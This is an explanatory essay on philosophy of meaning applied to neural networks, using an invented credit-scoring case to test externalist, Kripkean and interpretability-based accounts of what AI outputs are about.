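# Can theories of meaning explain what an AI system's outputs say and how they were produced?

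## The question and the terms it uses

A theory of content tries to explain what makes a word, thought or signal be about one thing rather than another, or about anything at all. Philosophers developed these theories for human speech and minds, and since about 2020 some have applied them to artificial neural networks, the programs used in credit scoring, image recognition and chatbots. People act every day on what they take these programs' outputs to mean, but the calculations that produce an output are long runs of numbers, and nobody can read a meaning directly from them.

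In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an invented case. Lucie applies for a mortgage on her bank's website, entering her financial history and the passwords to her social media accounts. Within minutes the bank turns her down. A neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550, which counts as very poor.

Lucie asks the bank what the number 550 means, and the bank tells her that it is a credit score, which represents how creditworthy she is. She then asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness, rather than of something else or of nothing. The bank shows her a diagram of the network and, when that doesn't help, describes how the programmers trained it. Finally, she asks which meaningful considerations led to the score. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that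 number has to do with her credit. The bank replies that only the network as a whole means anything. She then asks whether the score was due to her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where each of these appears in the input, but it can say little about how the network weighted them.

Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. Lucie could know that 550 is a credit score without knowing what makes it one. Even with a perfect explanation of that, she might still not know what lowered her own score. Cappelen and Dever focus mostly on what makes an output mean what it does, hoping that this will later help with particular outputs.

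### How a network comes by its outputs

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, applies a mathematical function and passes the result on. Each connection between neurons has a weight, a number that sets how much one neuron's output affects the next. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 neurons, and each neuron connects to every neuron in the following layer, so there are 9 × 128 × 128, or about 150,000, connections. The network takes in a list of about 100,000 whole numbers representing Lucie and outputs a single number between 1 and 1000.

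SmartCredit's programmers use an algorithm to set the network's weights from millions of old credit cases, each with a person's data and the score that a human assessor gave. They run a case through the network and measure the error, which is the distance between its output and the assessor's score. The algorithm then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and shifts the weights in the direction that reduces it. In the usual notation, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and η is a small step size. After enough rounds, the outputs are close to the human scores, and the programmers hope that this will also hold for new applicants. The bank adds that with other training cases, the same starting network could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation or their favourite films.

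A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is first trained without assessors. Engineers feed it an enormous amount of text and score it on how well it predicts the next word or piece of a word, so the text itself supplies the right answer. They then adjust the model with further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they preferred. Engineers also reward answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from such "post-training" and from extra computation at the time of use. For a theory of content, training on assessors' scores looks rather different from next-word prediction. The scores are an obvious candidate for what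 550 is about, whereas the target in next-word prediction is only a word, which was about whatever its writer had in mind.

None of this explains what the finished weights do. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability research tries to find out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes the mechanistic branch of this research as explaining behaviour by reference to a network's "internal representations and computations". Researchers in early studies of image networks looked at single neurons and the visual patterns that triggered them. Others trained probes, which are small models trained to predict a given piece of information, such as the length of a sentence, from the network's activations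 (the numbers inside it while it runs). More recently, researchers have looked for features, which are patterns that may spread over many neurons, and for the circuits that connect them.

This is, in effect, professional work on Lucie's question about 13,483, but it also uses the notion she wanted explained. Calling a pattern a representation of edges, or of late payments, already gives it a content. Barez and colleagues themselves urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. Cappelen and Dever go further and hold that understanding the computation, however well, does not settle what the content is.

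### Content, reference and truth

The content of a sentence is what it says. The content of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is that a certain tower stands in a certain city. Some things are not about anything, such as the left sock Alan Turing wore when he began his famous paper on computability, an example from Cappelen and Dever. Thoughts and perceptions, like sentences, have content. In an example from Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, someone who sees a cab coming is in a state whose content is the approaching cab. Whatever carries a content is its vehicle. The vehicle is ink for a printed sentence and nerve activity for a perception. For SmartCredit, it is the lit pixels of "550" or, perhaps, the activity of some of the neurons that helped produce that output.

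Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing it picks out. "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, but replacing "Barack Obama" with "John McCain" makes it false, because that name picks out a man who never held the office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) uses this example to introduce reference, then shows that content includes more than reference. "Clark Kent" and "Superman" refer to the same man but differ in meaning, since a person may believe that Superman can fly and deny that Clark Kent can. The same distinction applies to SmartCredit. If the old assessors had never made a mistake, "likely to repay" and "likely to please the assessors" would be true of exactly the same applicants, but the two phrases would still mean different things when applied to Lucie.

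The truth condition of a sentence or belief is how the world has to be for it to be true. The belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny, and one can know this without knowing whether today is sunny. A score is not a sentence, so it is more natural to call it accurate than true. If Lucie's score of 550 is about creditworthiness, it is accurate when her creditworthiness is that low.

A theory of content also has to allow for misrepresentation, which occurs when a state's content does not match how things are. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. Her belief is about a cat, and it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses as a foil a very crude theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. On that theory, because a small fox caused Joan's belief, its content must be something like "a cat or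 a small fox", which makes the belief true. Every mistake would become a correct report about a wider category in the same way. Similarly, if a credit score of 550 meant only "an applicant whose data produce 550", SmartCredit could never misjudge anybody. Lucie's complaint that her score is wrong makes sense only if the score is about something that it can misrepresent.

### Semantics and metasemantics

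The term "theory of meaning" is used for two kinds of theory. A semantic theory assigns contents to expressions, while a metasemantic theory identifies the facts that give the expressions those contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies a community's table manners. The anthropologist can describe the rules, or can explain what it is about the community that makes these rules, rather than others, its manners. The philosopher David Lewis warned in 1970 that mixing the two kinds of theory leads only to confusion.

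The bank could readily say that 550 means Lucie's credit is very poor, which is a semantic claim. What makes 550 mean that is a metasemantic question. Most of the theories that philosophers have tried out on AI systems are metasemantic. Each gives a rule for determining content from certain facts, such as a training history, a speaker's intentions or the relations among words.

Martínez divides the task further, into explaining what makes something a representation and explaining what a given representation represents. When the bank tells Lucie that a lone neuron's output means nothing, it denies that 13,483 is a representation. The bank accepts that 550 is a representation, so the remaining task is to explain why its content is creditworthiness.

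### Externalism and internalism

Metasemantic theories differ on where the facts that determine content lie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines externalism as the view that content depends in part on the world outside the thinker, and internalism as the view that it depends only on properties of the thinker's body, such as the brain.

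The best-known argument for externalism comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He describes a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its rivers and lakes contain a compound abbreviated XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth at that time, and his exact duplicate, with the same feelings and interior monologue, lives on Twin Earth. When they say "water", Oscar's word applies to H₂O and his twin's applies to XYZ, although nothing in their psychology differs. So what goes on in a speaker's head does not by itself determine what the speaker's words apply to.

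Putnam argues that even in 1750 the word "water" on Earth did not cover both liquids, because of how people explain such a word. They point to a glass and say "this is water", and they mean to include whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Science has to find out which liquids are the same, and that may take a long time. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake, which later chemists could correct without changing the meaning of the word.

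Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one is exactly like his concept of the other. His word "elm" still applies to elms, as it does when anyone else uses it. In 1979, the philosopher Tyler Burge gave the linguistic community an explicit role. In the version of his example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, a man called Larry believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false, since arthritis affects only the joints, but it is still about arthritis, because Larry follows his community's usage and would let a doctor correct him. If he had grown up, identical in every inner respect, among doctors who used the word for a wider range of ailments, his belief would have been true and about a different condition.

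Externalists can accept that inner states play a large part in determining meaning, and they don't have to place thoughts outside the head. The philosopher Donald Davidson used the comparison of sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it.

Internalists point out that a thirsty person would go to the tap whatever the chemistry of the liquid in the pipes. If content is meant to explain what people do, it seems that Oscar and his twin should share it. Tim Crane contests Burge's example, arguing that Larry has the same concept in both communities because his dispositions are the same in both, and that it was never the concept of arthritis. Others doubt that intuitions about invented planets can reveal what beliefs are. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, found no consensus and cited a 2009 survey in which a bare majority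 of philosophers called themselves externalists. Gertler also doubts that anyone has drawn the line between inside and outside well enough for the dispute to be genuine.

For a neural network, we can draw at least a workable line between inside and outside. The weights and activations are inside, while the training data, the programmers, the users and the things in the world are outside. The bank's two attempts to explain why 550 is about credit fall on different sides of this line, because the diagram describes the network's insides and the training history does not. Exact duplicates, which Putnam had to invent, are ordinary in computing, since anyone with a network's file can copy it.

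### What the question leaves aside

Whether an output has content is a separate question from whether the system is conscious. The sentence about the Eiffel Tower has content, though it isn't conscious. Cappelen and Dever therefore set aside consciousness and the debate over "strong AI", John Searle's 1980 term for the project of building machines that really think rather than just appear to. A critic may answer that ink has content only because conscious people give it content. That may be true, but it is a metasemantic claim that needs an argument, and it would still allow 550 to get its meaning from conscious people in the same way.

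Understanding is separate from saying something meaningful. A tourist who reads a line aloud from a phrasebook can ask the way to the station in a language she does not understand. If 550 is about credit, we can also ask whether SmartCredit must understand what money and borrowing are. Cappelen and Dever treat this question as pressing only once the output has some content.

Truth is the easiest of the three to confuse with content. Current AI systems sometimes fabricate information, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but fabricated sentences can still have meaning. A sentence about a court case that never took place can be false only if it says that the case took place. Fabrication is therefore a reason to distrust an output, but not enough by itself to show that the output has no meaning. Alfred, the sceptical engineer in Cappelen and Dever's book, wants only reliability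 from his programs, but reliability does not prove that their outputs have meaning. The number of rings in a tree stump matches the tree's age quite well in normal climates, but, as Martínez points out, the rings represent nothing to anything in the tree.

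## Why knowing the computation does not settle what the output is about

When Lucie asked why 550 was about her credit, the bank first showed her a diagram of the network. That kind of answer looks quite good for some programs. Cappelen and Dever give a few lines of code that test whether a number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it exactly. Given 5009, the program divides it by each whole number from 2 to 5008 and checks whether the remainder is zero. It never is, so the program prints "5009 is a prime number". Being prime consists in having no divisor in that range, so the program's steps seem to explain why the output means that 5009 is prime.

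SmartCredit offers nothing like this, because being a bad risk does not consist in any of the multiplications it performs. Cappelen and Dever describe three common reactions. Some people conclude that the network's outputs have no content. Others suppose that the content is an enormously complicated property that humans have no words for, and others hope that better tools will extract familiar contents from the weights. Cappelen and Dever think all three groups are wrong to look for the content in the computation.

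In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever acknowledge assuming that the symbol `%` in the prime tester's code corresponds to division, and they expect a fuller account to explain this from the machine's lower levels. But those levels contain only voltages, and somebody still has to say which voltages stand for which numbers. The programmer supplied the printed words by typing them between quotation marks. If she had typed "is a lucky number" instead, the machine would have done the same divisions and printed something with a different meaning.

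### The argument

This doubt applies to computations in general, and one can state it as an argument:

1. A complete account of a system's computation gives its internal states, such as numbers or voltages, and the rules by which one state leads to the next.
2. Two systems can have the same states and the same rules while their outputs are about different things.
3. What two systems have in common cannot, by itself, settle a matter on which they differ.
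4. So a complete account of the computation does not, by itself, settle what an output is about.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Most of the dispute is over whether two systems could be internally identical but differ in content.

### Two classifiers with the same weights

Take an invented classifier with two inputs. It multiplies the first by 1.2 and the second by −0.8, adds the results, and then adds a fixed number called the bias, here −0.2. For the input (1, 0.5) this gives

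1.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. For 0.6 it gives about 0.65.

Suppose a bank trained this classifier on loan records. The first input measures missed payments, the second measures income, and the bank marked a record 1 if the borrower defaulted. The output 0.65 seems to mean that this applicant has a 65 per cent chance of defaulting. Now suppose a factory trained its own classifier on machine records and got the same three numbers. Its first input measures vibration, its second measures maintenance, and the factory marked a record 1 if the machine broke down. Its output of 0.65 seems to mean that a machine will probably break down. Every step of the two calculations is the same, and an engineer could not tell which classifier was which by testing the weights or activations.

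If the two sets of records contain the same figures, row for row, and both networks start from the same weights, then the training runs also match, and the only remaining difference is where the figures came from. Knowing that the subject is loans would not fully settle what the output means either. Another bank might use savings and debts as its inputs and mark repayment as 1. Its network could arrive at the same weights, and its output of 0.65 would favor the applicant.

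This case resembles Twin Earth, and an internalist can resist it in much the way Crane resisted Burge. The internalist can say that the outputs share a single content, something like "the outcome marked 1 is likely", and that people interpret it as being about loans or machines. This reply is coherent, but its drawback is that Lucie's score would not be about credit; only the bank's reading of it would be. A sceptic who thinks that neither output has any content also denies that the contents differ, but that denial gives no reason to think content can be found in the weights.

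A more serious worry is that the two classifiers establish the point only for systems as simple as themselves. Three numbers can fit many different subjects, but a language model encodes a vast number of relations among words, and it is hard to think of a second subject that would fit them all equally well. Putnam's permutation argument is meant to show that even a complete set of relations can match the world in more than one way, but philosophers still dispute it.

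### A gate that computes AND or OR

We could at least say what the classifiers calculated. Work on logic gates, the small circuits from which engineers build computers, suggests that what a device computes sometimes depends on something outside it. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two inputs and one output. A voltage between 0.2 and 0.7 counts as low, and one between 1.0 and 1.5 counts as high. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

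| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The voltages are the same in the fourth and last columns. In the fourth, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. In the last, the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR.

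The engineer Ralph Slutz gave much the same example in about 1950, and the philosopher Oron Shagrir has done the most to develop it. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) call it "computational indeterminacy" when one physical system could be computing several functions and no fact determines which one it computes. Not every system is indeterminate in this way. A NOT gate turns low into high and high into low, so it still computes NOT if the readings are swapped. People also can't choose the voltage ranges as they please, because the table of voltages is a scientific hypothesis that must fit the evidence, as Fresco and colleagues stress. The claim of computational indeterminacy is therefore much more modest than the one Putnam and Searle once defended, that practically any physical system, suitably described, runs any program.

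How one groups the voltages can matter, as well as how one reads the groups. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, describe a device with low, middle and high ranges. The device can serve as an OR gate if one counts the middle range with the high one, but it computes "exactly one of the two" if one counts the middle range with the low one. Their other examples include the slide rule, which physically adds two lengths. The user reads the result as a product because the marks follow a logarithmic scale.

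Philosophers disagree about what settles such cases. Joe Dewhurst would identify the computation by its physical properties, such as the actual voltages, which leaves nothing to interpret. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and one that runs on water pressure would then compute different functions. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir argues that what the states represent helps to determine which mathematical function a system computes. If so, a full description of the computation would require knowing some of the content, and the first premise of the argument would need amending. Frances Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the function is determined by causal facts about the device's surroundings, such as how voltages at its sensors affect its behaviour, and not by what represents what. The gap argument requires only that the answer depend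 on something outside the device, and Shagrir and Egan both accept that.

### More than one account of the same network

Researchers who study trained networks can read every weight, so they know the arithmetic, but Lucie found the arithmetic unhelpful. They look for a simpler account, an algorithm whose steps the network carries out, and try to locate each step in the network. A single correct account of this kind would be a natural starting point for assigning contents to the network's parts.

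Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a network's computation has only one description, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They listed every circuit, or part of the network, that could compute XOR with the rest removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the neurons of each circuit as logic gates and found 45,543 in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They treated readings that differed only by exchanging 0 and 1 as the same, so the exchange that turns AND into OR did not inflate the count.

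They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each could be running. To test a placement, they replaced an internal value with the one it would have had on another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Networks that had to compute several gates at once, up to four, had fewer possible accounts, so spare capacity may partly explain why there were so many. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished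 handwritten 0s from 1s.

These are toy networks, and the evidence from real language models is mixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models of the Pythia family, varying only how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, yet connections specific to one range of word frequency generally helped in the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the frequency ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The circuits may therefore be samples of one computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its circuits were not interchangeable.

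*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies two-step questions, such as a riddle that leads through Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, to the answer Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question usually shifted the model towards "Simba", or whatever the middle step was. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group shifted the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each shift it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been confident.

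How many algorithms fit a network also depends on how freely researchers may translate its activations into an algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation is unrestricted. Language models with random, untrained weights scored 100 per cent on the usual test of whether a model implements a given algorithm, in this case one that works out who receives a drink in a sentence about John and Mary. The result is similar to Putnam and Searle's old claim. Allowing only linear translations blocks it, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, which is disputed.

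There may still be facts about which networks work in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether networks do so without stating the algorithm they use. They devised six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and built 100 networks for each. Four of the procedures use sorting and two use counting. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, networks with different sorting procedures scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting and counting networks scored 0.01. The test therefore detects real differences in method, but the bank's and the factory's classifiers would have to count as the same under it, since their activations never differ.

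The gap argument doesn't depend on any of this, since its conclusion is that the content remains open even given a single complete account of the computation. It matters more to someone who hopes to work out the content from the algorithm. If one account describes a neuron as checking for late payments *and* low income, and an equally successful account describes it as checking for something else, the tests don't show which of these the neuron represents. Méloux and colleagues point out that having several accounts may be fine if the aim is to predict and control a network. It is much less satisfactory for answering Lucie's question about 13,483.

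### The comparison with money

Cappelen and Dever compare looking for content inside a network to looking for the source of money's value inside bills and coins. Money has value because of how people treat it, so examining its molecules won't explain that value, and neither will examining larger features such as the threads in the paper or the ridges on the coins. In the same way, they argue, AI content is "a problem at the level of environmental and sociological detail". They allow that social facts may ultimately rest on physical ones, but think that an explanation of value would still have to go through the social facts.

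The doubloon doesn't quite fit, because its value depends on both what it is made of and what people want. Melted down, it is still worth a good deal because people want gold.

Even for paper money, the comparison may prove less than it seems to. Almost any durable token could serve as money if people agreed to use it, but it isn't obvious that any network could serve as a credit scorer. Suppose the bank had mistakenly installed a network with random weights. Perhaps its 550 would still be an assessment of Lucie's credit, though a worthless one, as a stopped clock still shows a time. Or perhaps it would be a number that the bank had mistaken for an assessment. The comparison with money favours the first view but gives little reason to choose it.

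### What the inside still contributes

Cappelen and Dever give a weaker and a stronger version of their conclusion. When they define externalism carefully, they allow that a person's internal state may help fix content. By the last chapter, they hold that AI content can be found only by looking at external factors. The classifiers and the gate support the weaker version. In both examples, the internal workings stay the same while the surroundings or the reading change, and the content seems to change with them, so the internal workings are not enough to fix the content. To show that they are irrelevant, one would have to change them, keep everything else fixed, and find that the content never changed.

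The output's meaning would probably change if the weights were different. Suppose the bank uses the same loan records, but a bug holds both weights at zero during training, so that only the bias can adjust. If 65 in every 100 borrowers in the records defaulted, the bias will settle at about 0.6, and the classifier will output 0.65 for everybody. The applicant with the input (1, 0.5) gets the same number as before, from the same bank and the same records. But nothing about her now affects the number, and it seems to mean at most that about 65 per cent of borrowers default. An externalist could insist that it is still a forecast about her, though a crude one. Such cases don't prove that the weights help determine what an output means, but they make it hard to dismiss the weights altogether.

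Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a more general reason for examining a system's internal workings. Philosophers often hold that an internal state gets its content from its role in a working system, meaning what causes it and what it causes. To find such states, we first have to divide the system into parts that make a causal difference, and an account of its algorithm does that. In one of their examples, a small network takes four inputs and checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether the two checks agree. A pair of hidden neurons carries the result of the first check. The two neurons have equal values when the first two inputs match, so neither value alone is enough to determine the result. The pair is therefore a candidate for carrying content, as a unit larger than a single neuron but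 smaller than the whole network.

We can tell from the algorithm that the pair tracks a match between two inputs, but not whether those inputs are signatures on a cheque or readings from two thermometers. To find that out, we have to look at what the network is connected to. The records, the trainers' aims and how others use the results could all be relevant, and the bank's and the factory's classifiers differ in all three. But these facts can also support different conclusions about a single classifier. If the factory downloads the bank's file and finds that it predicts breakdowns rather well, the records and the trainers' aims still suggest that the output is about loans, while its present use suggests that it is about machines.

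## Content fixed by training: labels, scoring and the source of the data

If history fixes content, the output of the factory's copy is about loans, because the bank trained the classifier on loans. Cappelen and Dever develop a theory of this kind for SmartCredit. They start from Saul Kripke's account of names in human language, which he gave in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, and change the parts that a neural network can't satisfy.

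### Kripke's account of names

Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. Many people can say only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others, but they still refer to Feynman when they use his name. All some people believe about Columbus is that he was the first European to reach America and the first person to think the earth was round. Both beliefs are false, but they are still about Columbus.

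Kripke's alternative has three steps. The first is anchoring, which he called an initial baptism, where someone names a thing by pointing to it or describing it. An astronomer could have named Neptune before anybody had seen it, by describing it as the planet that was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. In the second step, other people pick up the name, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. In Kripke's example, a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark lacks this intention. The third step is later use, where a speaker at the end of this chain of speakers refers to the thing first named, even if she knows little about it and has forgotten where she heard the name.

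Kripke treated words for kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger", in much the same way as names of people and planets. But as Michaelson (2022) points out, he explicitly denied that he was offering a full theory of names.

As it stands, the account doesn't fit a classifier. Suppose SmartCredit's output for Lucie is the phrase "high risk" rather than a number. SmartCredit never picked out a sample of risky applicants and decided what to call them. It also didn't intend to use the phrase as the bank's assessors used it, since an algorithm only adjusted its weights until the errors were small.

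### Training in place of a baptism

Cappelen and Dever consider existing theories of content "parochial", because philosophers built them around features that human communication happens to have, so they don't conclude that the output has no content. They propose asking what a baptism and an intention achieve in the human case, and then looking for something in the machine's history that achieves the same.

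Training, like a baptism, connects an expression with a sample of what it will be about. The assessors marked some past applicants "high risk", and the algorithm fitted the network to their marks. On this view, the output is about the property of being high risk because the network came to produce it in response to cases that had the property. A human speaker's intention to follow earlier speakers ties later uses of an expression to its baptism. The stored weights provide this link in SmartCredit, because training on the past cases set the weights that the network now uses in Lucie's case.

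The theory gives sensible answers in simple cases. SmartCredit's outputs can have content without the system knowing what a loan is, just as a speaker can refer to Feynman without knowing any physics. SmartCredit can also be wrong about Lucie, because the earlier applicants determined which property its output attributes to her, and she may not have it. The bank's and the factory's original classifiers can differ in content despite having the same weights, because one was trained on data about borrowers and the other on data about machines.

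### Which property the labels pick out

Cappelen and Dever identify several choices that someone who wants to use the theory has to make about how it should work. Most of these choices arise because a set of labelled cases can fit more than one property.

Suppose the assessors marked 1,000 past applicants as high risk. Of these, 900 were high risk, and the other 100 were reliable renters, marked because the assessors were prejudiced against renters and marked every one of them as high risk. "High risk" fits 900 of the cases, while "high risk or a renter" fits them all. If the output is about whichever property fits the labels best, it is about being high risk or a renter, and SmartCredit is right whenever it applies the output to a reliable renter. Joan's fox raised the same problem for the crude causal theory. A theory that uses labels to fix content therefore has to allow for mislabelled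 cases, as human teaching does. A child can learn the word "water" from ten glasses even if one of them contains gin. But it is hard to say how many mistakes are too many. If only 400 of the 1,000 had been high risk, one might doubt that the output was about risk at all.

We could appeal to what the assessors meant. They intended to mark the high-risk applicants, so the label picks out those applicants, however often the assessors got it wrong. This brings human intentions back in, but they are intentions the assessors really had, and SmartCredit needs none of its own. A more serious drawback is that training would do very little to fix the content. If the assessors' intention settles the content by itself, a network that learned nothing from their marks would have the same content as one that learned a great deal. The assessors may also have had different intentions, since one might have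 been thinking of people who miss a payment and another of people who never repay the money.

The other option is to go by what the marked applicants actually had in common. This works well for Putnam's example of water, because the samples share a chemical nature. People who default on loans probably have no such hidden nature. They share many properties, and pointing at them doesn't select one. Philosophers call this the qua-problem, from the Latin for "as", because someone who points to a tiger to name its kind could be naming it as a tiger, as a cat or as an animal.

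A different difficulty arises when engineers add artificial records to a training set, for instance because real defaults are rare. Such a record describes no real person, so it can't put the network in contact with an actual high-risk applicant. It might still anchor the output by description, as with Neptune, if it amounts to "a person like this would be high risk". But a description can do that only if it already has content, which here would come from the engineers who wrote it or from the real cases they based it on. A few invented records among many real ones are only a small problem for the theory. If all the records were invented, training could pass on content that people had already supplied, but it's hard to see how it could be the original source of any.

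### Copies, retraining and drift

The factory's copy got its weights from the bank's training. If stored weights are enough to preserve content, the copy's outputs are about loans, and the factory's staff are misreading them. Some people will accept this. But the factory took something over for its own purpose, roughly as the aardvark's owner did. Kripke could say that the owner had started a new use of "Napoleon" because the owner didn't intend to follow the old one. If the second step no longer requires an intention to follow the old use, we can't tell a copy that continues that use from one that starts a new one. The obvious repair is to consider what the factory's staff intend, or whether they have checked the outputs against actual breakdowns.

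A related worry is that speakers in a chain are linked not only by causes but also by a shared practice of using the name. Ostertag (2025) calls it a "thorny question" what it could mean for an AI tool to engage in a practice, and cites Cappelen and Dever's chapter as an attempt to address it.

The bank may also keep training its own classifier. An initial baptism is a fixed historical fact, so Kripke's followers needed to explain how reference could change later. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, explains that a name is typically "grounded" in its bearer many times, whenever people encounter the bearer after the first naming. A later round of training could similarly count as a further grounding. Suppose the bank retrains SmartCredit on some cases from a branch that also marks people as high risk if they are likely to repay early, because the bank then earns less interest.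 At some point the output might also come to cover early repayment. It isn't clear that this would depend on the number of cases, because a short round of retraining can change a network's outputs substantially.

The problem is worse if the bank uses SmartCredit's own verdicts as labels for training the next version. If the verdicts only pass on the old label, any mistakes in them remain mistakes and may accumulate. If each round of training grounds the label anew, its content may gradually shift to fit the mistakes until they no longer count as mistakes. Lucie would presumably prefer the first view, but we can't determine from Kripke's account or the comparison with training when each view applies.

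### How the scoring rule could matter

Besides labels, training uses a rule for measuring how far an output is from its label. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the choice of rule could also affect content.

Suppose SmartCredit outputs a probability *p* that an applicant is high risk, and the applicant is high risk. One common scoring rule is the squared error, (1 − *p*)², whose average over many cases is the Brier score. Another is log loss, which here is −ln *p*. Both are zero when *p* is 1, but they differ for confident mistakes: as *p* approaches 0, the squared error approaches 1, while log loss grows without limit.

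| Probability given to a true case | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 4.605 |
| 0.001 | 0.9980 | 6.908 |
| Increase | about 2% | 50% |

Cappelen and Dever print the first squared error as 1.9602, twice the 0.9801 that their formula gives. The printed figure includes a second squared term, for the outcome "not high risk", which is missing from the formula. The percentage increase is the same either way.

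With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the two rules would lead to the same outputs. If 30 in every 100 applicants with the same data are high risk, both rules give the best average score to a network that outputs 0.30 for them. Real networks have to trade some errors against others, and log loss puts much more weight on removing a few extreme mistakes than the other rule does.

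The rule affects content only if we suppose that an output is about whichever property the network's outputs match best, and that requires a way to measure the match. Cappelen and Dever's rival to "high risk" is a disjunctive property (one with an "or" in it) whose conditions are different for bitcoin speculators. We can define it so that a person has it if she is high risk and doesn't speculate in bitcoin, or speculates in bitcoin and isn't high risk. The two properties then differ only in how they apply to bitcoin speculators.

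Suppose ten of the applicants are bitcoin speculators, all high risk. SmartCredit gives nine of them a probability of 0.6 and the tenth a probability of 0.001. The right answer for all ten was 1 if the output is about being high risk, and 0 if it is about the disjunctive property.

| Candidate content | Total squared error | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 9 × 0.4² + 0.999² ≈ 2.44 | 9 × 0.511 + 6.908 ≈ 11.5 |
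| The disjunctive property | 9 × 0.6² + 0.001² ≈ 3.24 | 9 × 0.916 + 0.001 ≈ 8.2 |

A lower total means a better match, so "high risk" is the better match under squared error and the disjunctive property is the better match under log loss. SmartCredit leaned towards the right answer on nine of the ten high-risk speculators, but under log loss its one extreme wrong answer outweighs the other nine.

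The natural measure would be the rule the programmers used in training, but then two banks with the same records and outputs could have scores about different properties just because their programmers had picked different formulas, which would be odd. It also seems wrong for one terrible answer to change what every other output means, when we could just say that SmartCredit was terribly wrong about the tenth speculator. If the assessors had marked all ten as high risk, the labels would support saying this. The scoring rule is more likely to matter where the labels don't determine the content, for example if the training records contained no bitcoin speculators. Even then, a more general principle for choosing between candidate contents might rule out the disjunctive property.

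### How a score can be about Lucie

Even if the output does mean "high risk", it also has to be about somebody. Lucie's name may not be in the network's input, so it isn't obvious what makes the output about her.

Kripke's point about Columbus applies here too, and suggests that the score is about the person the data came from, whether or not the data are true of her. Suppose the bank's records show two late payments that Lucie never made, and by chance a woman in another city fits the faulty data exactly. If the score were about whoever fits the data, it would be about that woman and might well be accurate, and Lucie could not complain that the bank had got *her* wrong.

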